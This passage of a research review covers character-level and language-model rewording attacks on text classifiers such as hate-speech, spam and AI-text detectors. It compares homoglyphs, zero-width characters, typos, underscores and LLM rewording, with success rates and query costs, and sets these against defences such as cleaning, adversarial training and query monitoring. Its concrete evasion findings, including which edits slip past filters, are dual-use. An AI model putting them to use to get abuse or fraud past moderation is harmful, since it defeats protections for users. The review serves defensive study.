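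Khan and P had much less success with character edits. They fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 ordinary examples and 761 attacked ones, and compared it with a version whose extra 761 examples were unaltered. The attacks mixed misleading sentences, character noise and filler. This training cut the success rate of new misleading sentences, such as a false claim that a reviewer had already confirmed the answer, from 33% to 3%. The summary figure for character edits fell from 25% to 20%, but that average includes harmless filler text. The success rate of Unicode edits alone fell by about three points, from 34.7%. When all 761 examples contained character noise, it fell by 3.7 points.

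The two studies differ in that Charmer-trained BERT was tested on the attack it had trained on, while Laya was tested on soft hyphens, full-width letters and other edits that were absent from its training. Misleading sentences mention one of the possible answers, which is a pattern a model can learn. But a soft hyphen and a Greek look-alike produce quite different tokens, so training on one helps little with the other.

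Training on random noise can also make models less sensitive to noise. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), models trained on either character or word noise had a character-noise sensitivity score of 0.17, compared with 0.30 without this training. Surprisingly, word noise helped as much as character noise, even though the same study found that character edits change the token sequence six to ten times as much as word edits at the same rate. These results don't contradict the failure of word training against Charmer, because random noise is a milder test than an attack that searches for the worst edit.

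Khan and colleagues added a third label, "abstain", and trained their German classifiers to assign it to attacked text instead of trying to classify that text as hateful or not. Character attacks then succeeded on 1% of posts in one collection and 11.1% in the other. When a classifier abstains, the post remains unclassified, but a platform could send it to a moderator.

Khan and P found that low confidence is also a fairly good warning of an attack. It distinguished texts altered by successful Unicode and filler attacks from the unaltered originals with an AUROC of 0.84. A threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary items wrongly flagged 15% when the items came from a new subject or other languages, so moderators would have more to check than planned.

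### Models that read characters or bytes

If typos harm a model by splitting words into unfamiliar tokens, a model that reads characters or bytes directly might avoid the problem. Recent tests with random typos support this. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to noise, while those with smaller units split misspelled words more consistently. *KOMBO* (2026) raised the rate of typos in Korean text from 0% to 40%. Models that read characters, or the smaller parts that make up a Korean character, got worse gradually, while subword models were highly vulnerable.

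*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps an ordinary subword tokenizer but builds each token's vector from the bytes it contains and their positions. A one-letter typo therefore preserves most of the information, even if the tokenizer splits the word. On 110 pairs of clean and misspelled prompts, typos changed this model's predictions less than those of a model with ordinary vectors. The test was small and used only one trained copy of each model.

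Pruthi and colleagues found the opposite when an attacker chose the typos. Character and subword models were more vulnerable than word-based ones, because each misspelling gives them a different input. A character model may handle the average typo better but still give an attacker more chances to find one that causes an error. The newer studies used random typos, so they don't show whether today's models are still more vulnerable to chosen ones.

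Reading bytes is also unlikely to solve homoglyphs, because a Latin "a" and its Cyrillic look-alike have different bytes, which don't show that the letters look the same. Inserting a zero-width space after every letter would give the model three invisible bytes for each visible one. Text would therefore still be worth cleaning before a byte-level model reads it.

### Whether easy cleaning makes the attacks unimportant

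A short program can reverse most homoglyphs and zero-width characters, so one could argue that these attacks exploit only careless engineering. *Attacking Only Half the Data* roughly agrees, arguing that results on uncleaned text measure whether someone processed the text, not how good the detector is. On that reading, Binoculars and RADAR fail dramatically under homoglyphs because the text was not preprocessed.

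The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes that operators do clean their text, and many of the detectors and classifiers in these studies received it uncleaned. It also assumes that the cleaning covers the edit an attacker uses. Khan and P measured how much this matters. They wrote the cautious cleaning program described above to deal with a few known attacks, including zero-width spaces and Cyrillic look-alikes, and fixed its code before seeing any results on other edits. They wrote a second program with the full list of attacks in mind. On 12 Unicode edits outside the first program's design, the share of correct answers that Laya lost was:

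- 34.9% without cleaning
- 23.7% with the first program
- 1.5% with the second

Broad cleaning therefore works very well, but most of the damage remains after narrow cleaning. Khan and P acknowledge that the second program's 1.5% is a best case, because its developers knew which attacks to expect. Still, Unicode's characters are public and finite, so an operator can prepare for them in a way that isn't possible with synonyms.

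Some character edits use only ordinary characters, such as the underscore, which none of the three Unicode steps would change. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, tested two hate-speech classifiers on about 20,000 tweets. Replacing every space with an underscore moved 78.5% of the tweets out of the first classifier's "toxic" category, compared with 57.2% for homoglyphs in a few words and 46.9% for zero-width spaces. The three edits ranked in the same order on the second classifier.

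Kahu and Ahuja suggest a separate remedy for each edit, such as treating underscores as spaces and using a dictionary to split words that an attacker has run together. They didn't test these remedies, and they note that some would make mistakes. For example, a dictionary isn't enough to determine whether "nowhere" was originally one word or "now here".

An operator whose users all write in English could reject every character outside a short approved list. This would stop invisible edits without requiring a table of look-alikes, but attackers could still use the letters and punctuation on an ordinary keyboard, which are all that Charmer's most common edits require.

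## Attackers with little money, skill or access

The claim that character edits suit attackers with few resources leaves open which resources those attackers lack. The table separates five.

| Resource | Attacks that need little or none of it | Attacks that need a lot of it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Blind edits; a single rewording by a language model | Charmer, TypoAttack and any ranked search on a long text |
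| Confidence scores | Blind edits; trial and error using only the label | DeepWordBug, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and Charmer |
| Computing power | Typos, homoglyphs and zero-width characters | BERT-ATTACK, which runs a language model of its own |
| Expertise | Misspelling by hand; asking a chatbot to reword the text | Any attack that the attacker has to program |
| Time | Automated attacks | Trying out edits by hand |

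Only some character attacks suit an attacker with few resources. A blind homoglyph attack needs hardly any of the five resources, while Charmer, which also edits characters, needs confidence scores and about 2,000 queries for a short sentence.

A lack of computing power probably limits these attackers least. Vitorino and colleagues ran their three attacks and five target models on a machine whose graphics card had only 8 GB of memory. Published software has also reduced the expertise an attacker needs. Someone with basic programming skills can run TextFooler from a library without understanding how it works. Money matters mainly because it buys the other resources, such as extra accounts or another person's time.

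### Four assumptions about real attackers

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that most research on text attacks has the wrong attacker in mind. They consider someone who wants to post abuse on a site that filters it, and make four assumptions about that person:

1. The attacker learns only whether the filter accepted the post, and gets no confidence values.
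2. The attacker doesn't have to hide the edits. Readers must be able to understand the abuse, but it doesn't matter if they notice that someone has tampered with the text.
3. The attacker can't make hundreds of queries for each message.
4. The attacker knows nothing about language processing and uses simple tricks.

If these assumptions are right, most word-level attacks are impractical. They need confidence values and many queries, depend on synonym databases or language models, and put effort into fluency that the attacker doesn't need. The first assumption also counts against DeepWordBug, which needs confidence values too. In one of the paper's examples, the word-level attack PWWS changes "place" to "topographic" and "toaster" to "wassailer". The paper's imitation of a real attacker puts a space inside a swear word and adds "peace peace peace" at the end.

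Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that no human could detect, and found no convincing case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match, for example, has to get the video past a copyright detector, but the viewers want the stream to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping. Spammers have even more freedom, because they can write any message that delivers the advertisement. They have no original text to preserve, so edit distance matters little to them.

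But readers do not always tolerate visible changes to the text. The audience for an insult may not mind an extra space in it, whereas a misspelled bank name could make the target of a fraud suspicious. Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Their second assumption therefore fits abuse better than fraud, where the risk of suspicion favours homoglyphs and zero-width characters over typos.

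For the fourth assumption, they cite security research on illicit advertising and show five Chinese social media posts. Some of the writers replaced characters with others that look or sound similar. Another post advertises scandalous photographs of a celebrity and ends with unrelated words about teeth and swollen gums. These five chosen posts show that people use such tricks, but not how often.

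### Advbench and ROCKET

To test attacks under these conditions, Chen and colleagues assembled Advbench, a collection of ten datasets covering five security-related tasks. They trained a BERT classifier on each dataset and gave the attacks access only to the labels the classifier predicted.

They also wrote their own attack, ROCKET, to imitate people who use simple tricks. It first adds harmless words to the text, such as "peace" in an abusive post. It then picks a few words at random, makes random typos in them and queries the classifier. If the label doesn't change, it tries other words until it reaches a limit.

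The table gives each attack's success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets. SememePSO is a word-level attack that uses particle swarm search.

| Dataset | BERT-ATTACK | SememePSO | DeepWordBug | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy news (LUN) | 7.0% (3,967) | 0.9% (2,021) | 0.2% (287) | 7.2% (300) |
| Satirical news (SATNews) | 30.6% (5,102) | 4.2% (2,217) | 1.9% (431) | 4.4% (324) |
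| Unverified reviews (Amazon-LB) | 43.0% (1,625) | 23.8% (1,628) | 12.4% (162) | 38.7% (219) |
| Computer-written reviews (CGFake) | 94.6% (401) | 67.2% (689) | 68.8% (75) | 97.2% (37) |
| Hate speech on Twitter (HSOL) | 56.8% (139) | 66.9% (233) | 85.4% (22) | 72.4% (19) |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw2018) | 40.4% (451) | 51.9% (539) | 57.6% (46) | 64.2% (79) |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 2.2% (4,336) | 0.9% (1,946) | 0.0% (264) | 1.1% (60) |
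| Spam (Enron) | 1.4% (2,955) | 1.0% (1,725) | 0.0% (182) | 6.5% (57) |
| Sensitive emails (EDENCE) | 90.3% (141) | 79.6% (231) | 79.9% (27) | 84.5% (21) |
| Sensitive emails (FAS) | 92.4% (306) | 61.4% (507) | 77.6% (40) | 82.0% (53) |

The tests also included TextFooler and PWWS, which succeeded less often than BERT-ATTACK on every dataset.

DeepWordBug needed at most a fifth of BERT-ATTACK's queries, but had a higher success rate only on the two datasets of abusive posts. ROCKET also needed far fewer queries than BERT-ATTACK on all ten datasets, and had a higher success rate on five of them.

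On hate speech from Twitter, DeepWordBug's misspellings succeeded on 85.4% of posts with 22 queries, but the setting in the table appears to let it misspell up to 25 words, and these posts average only 14. With a stricter limit, apparently five words, it succeeded on 56.4% of posts with 21 queries. BERT-ATTACK had practically the same success rate but needed more than six times as many queries.

Neither attack had much success on spam. Without scores, DeepWordBug can hardly rank the words, so it probably picks them almost arbitrarily. That can work in a 14-word post, but a handful of arbitrary typos barely affects a 300-word email. Chen and colleagues attribute the low success rates on some tasks to the lack of scores and to the classifiers' accuracy, which is above 99% on both spam datasets.

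Success rates also don't measure whether the abuse survived. Three annotators rated samples of the altered texts from 0 (original malicious meaning gone) to 2 (meaning intact). On the abusive posts, ROCKET scored 1.98 and the stricter DeepWordBug 1.45, while the setting that reached 85.4% scored 1.03. BERT-ATTACK scored 0.35, so most of its successes had lost the attacker's meaning. This is good evidence that misspelling suits abuse better than word substitution does, at least under these conditions.

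ROCKET's results are weaker evidence about character edits than they appear, because the words it added may account for most of the effect. Its altered hate-speech posts had an average edit distance of 1,083, because it added the word "peace" 180 times to each. Each copy adds six characters, including a space, so the copies account for 1,080 edits and leave about three for the typos. Chen and colleagues also chose the harmless words by comparing word frequencies in labelled data, and set the number of copies partly by how well the attack performed. A real attacker would need extra queries for that tuning, which the average of 19 queries doesn't include.

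They tried one defence, which replaces unusually rare words with more common ones. On the hate-speech posts, it restored 85% of TextFooler's successful texts and 17% of BERT-ATTACK's, but only 13% of ROCKET's and 1% of DeepWordBug's. They conclude that defences need to improve against simple attacks. However, this defence was built to catch word substitutions, and they didn't test a spelling corrector. The TextFooler result also shows that an operator can sometimes reverse the effect of word substitutions, though the defence restored only 4% of TextFooler's texts on the computer-written reviews.

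### People who replace words by hand

The third assumption is that real attackers can't make as many queries as word-level attacks need. This holds for the published attack programs, but a person may need far fewer queries. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa sentiment classifier by replacing single words in film reviews. The workers had to preserve the meaning and grammar, and saw the classifier's confidence after each change.

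They changed the label of 48.8% of the 170 reviews. Their successful examples that kept the original sentiment took an average of 10.9 queries, compared with 293 for the word-level attack BAE, 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for SememePSO.

The figure of 10.9 understates the work because it leaves out the queries needed to rank words by their importance to the classifier. The website highlighted the most important words for the workers. Without the highlighting, a worker would have had to guess which words to change or make an extra query for each word in the review.

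The people were also less careful than the programs. A second group of crowdworkers found that only 58% of the successful human examples kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler. Roughly 28% of the attempts therefore gave a usable result. The workers took 111 minutes on average to attack four reviews, or about 28 minutes each, which works out at more than an hour and a half for every usable example. (They had to try at least 15 changes per review, so someone who stopped at the first success would be faster.)

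Word substitution by hand therefore uses fewer queries but takes a lot of time. It doesn't seem to need expertise, since researchers with experience in language processing succeeded less often than the crowdworkers. It would suit someone who wants to get one important message through a filter, but not someone who sends thousands of different ones.

The study also tested the workers without these restrictions. They succeeded 86% of the time when they could replace words without preserving the meaning, and 80% of the time when they wrote a misleading review from scratch. So much of the difficulty came from having to keep someone else's text almost intact. Gilmer and colleagues point out that spammers don't have this restriction.

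### Rewording by a language model

Attackers can now use a language model to reword a message with little time or skill and without querying the filter. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested this on SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make old spam that the filter had caught less aggressive and less like spam. Each rewording cost about 0.17 cents.

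With almost all the technical headers removed, 73.7% of the blindly reworded emails passed the filter, compared with 9.4% with the original headers. Blind word substitution, a simpler attack that replaced more than 750 typical spam words with milder ones from a fixed list, succeeded on 0% and 0.4% respectively.

The 73.7% needs careful interpretation because it covers only spam that SpamAssassin still caught without the headers. Removing the headers had already let 91% of the spam through before any rewording, leaving 189 emails. After refusals and errors, 137 remained, and 101 of the reworded versions passed. The 9.4% is more realistic because real filters use headers too. It also suggests that any text attack against email can fail because of how the message was sent, even if the attacker disguises the wording perfectly.

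*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) reports that in the tests of *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), rewording by a language model also substantially reduced detection by Gmail's filter and by Proofpoint, a commercial product. SpamAssassin is therefore not the only filter with this weakness.

SpamAssassin is also a counterexample to the first of the four assumptions. Anyone can run a copy of it, as Josten and Weis did, make as many queries as they like and read the score of each message, although that copy may differ from the one that protects a particular mailbox.

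Criminals already use language models. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), produced with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago, analyses unwanted and malicious email from February 2022 to April 2025. By the end of that period, their detector attributed 51% of the spam to language models, but only 14% of the more targeted emails that try to trick a company into making a payment. Some of the spam consisted of reworded variants of one message, and Barracuda suggests that the senders were testing which wording got past defences and attracted more clicks.

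The AI-written emails had fewer grammatical errors than the others. The study's lead author, Wei Hao, told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers mainly use AI "to evade spam filters and to reduce grammatical errors and typos". If so, many spammers are moving away from visible misspellings. But the researchers inferred these motives from the emails, and the analysis doesn't show how many of the reworded messages reached an inbox.

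Cheap language models have removed much of the advantage of character edits for attackers who can reword their message. Both methods can work without expertise or querying the classifier, but rewording produces more natural text and can also make the message more persuasive. In an experiment with 7,700 people, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that emails tailored by a language model got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, at little extra cost.

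Character edits still have an advantage over word substitution when a message must contain particular words. A fraudster who impersonates a bank has to show the bank's name, and someone who wants to use a particular slur won't want to replace it with a milder word. Language models may also refuse to help. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about a fifth of the requests from Josten and Weis, and GPT-4o refused nearly 95%. An attacker can also combine the two methods by having a language model write the message and then disguising the one name a filter is likely to look for.

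### Altered characters in real messages

Security companies have found attackers using invisible characters in this way. In January 2025, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an example of a phishing email that impersonated the antivirus brand Norton LifeLock. The sender had put two kinds of zero-width character between the letters of the brand name.

Talos describes this as one form of "hidden text salting", in which senders add content that the recipient can't see, and reports that the technique became more common in the second half of 2024. In a later report, Talos counted hidden content in emails that customers had reclassified during one month of 2025, and found it much more often in spam than in legitimate mail. That count covers formatting tricks, such as text with a font size of zero, but not zero-width characters, and it includes harmless uses, such as layouts for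 different screen sizes. The reports therefore show that criminals use zero-width characters, but not how often.

*BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a better measurement for look-alike letters. It uses 262,258 emails that people reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud between May 2017 and January 2022. Many threaten to release an embarrassing video unless the victim pays. After removing non-English text, the researchers divided the emails into 325,580 passages and checked them for altered characters. They found look-alikes in 26,591 passages, or 8.2%, mostly in place of vowels.

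Look-alike letters appeared regularly in these scams, though most passages had none. The share may be quite different in other kinds of spam, because the collection contains only emails that people reported to one website. It also can't show whether the look-alikes got emails past spam filters, because people can report emails they found in their spam folders.

The best evidence from social platforms is the collection of online misspellings that Le and colleagues used to build ANTHRO. It shows that people write huge numbers of altered spellings. But many write "ign0rant" as a joke or out of habit, so the collection doesn't measure how many were trying to avoid a filter.

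Google replaced the part of Gmail's spam classifier that turns text into vectors with RETVec, a system designed to resist altered characters. The share of spam detected rose by 38%, and false alarms fell by 19.4%. These figures cover all spam, so they don't show how much of the gain came from messages with altered characters.

### Rate limits, bans and query monitoring

The benefit of using fewer queries depends on what limits the attacker. When Kahu and Ahuja asked for access to the Perspective toxicity classifier, Google first allowed them ten queries a second and later raised the limit to 50. At the higher rate, even the 2,000 queries that Charmer needs for a sentence take only 40 seconds, and the difference between DeepWordBug's 22 queries and BERT-ATTACK's 139 is irrelevant. This kind of limit protects the service from overload but hardly hinders an attack.

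The number of queries an attack needs matters much more if an attacker can only query a filter by posting. At 50 posts a day, the limit Przybyła and colleagues used in their tests, 139 queries would take nearly three days and 2,000 would take 40. DeepWordBug's 22 would fit into one day. Needing fewer queries is therefore a real advantage against a social platform, but not against a service that scores text on request.

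An account ban could remove even that advantage. An attacker who sees only labels learns mostly from rejected posts, so 22 queries may mean that the platform has rejected a dozen or more abusive messages from the same account. Suspending users after several failed attempts, as Hosseini and colleagues suggested in 2017, could stop DeepWordBug and ROCKET as well as BERT-ATTACK. The attacker would then need more accounts, which take money or time to get.

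Vitorino and colleagues propose a program that would compare recent queries as they arrive, temporarily block any suspiciously similar series and pass it to security staff. They did not test the idea, but it suits these attacks, because a search submits dozens or hundreds of versions of one text that differ by a word or a letter. The program would have to clean the text first, since homoglyphs and invisible characters could make two versions measure as less similar than they look to a reader.

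Monitoring would also raise false alarms. Someone whose comment the filter wrongly rejects may make small changes and try again, which looks just like the start of an attack. In email, near-identical messages are normal because newsletters and receipts follow a template. Spammers can also vary the wording of each message. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale*, which summarises research by the security company Cofense, describes campaigns of many emails that differ slightly in wording and structure.

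Rate limits and monitoring can't catch a blind attack, because the attacker submits only the final message. But if the attacker always applies the same rule, regardless of the defender's model, the defender can collect examples of the rule's output and train on them, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. Real scammers seem to be predictable in this way. A character-level model that Lee and colleagues trained to restore altered text got 99.8% of the words right in passages that scammers had altered, and 95.3% in passages that the researchers had altered artificially.

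Tricks that cost nothing may stop working once an operator has seen enough of them, so an attacker who depends on them may have to keep finding new ones. When Kahu and Ahuja resubmitted the misspelled phrases that Hosseini and colleagues had used to fool Perspective, the classifier gave the phrases high toxicity scores.
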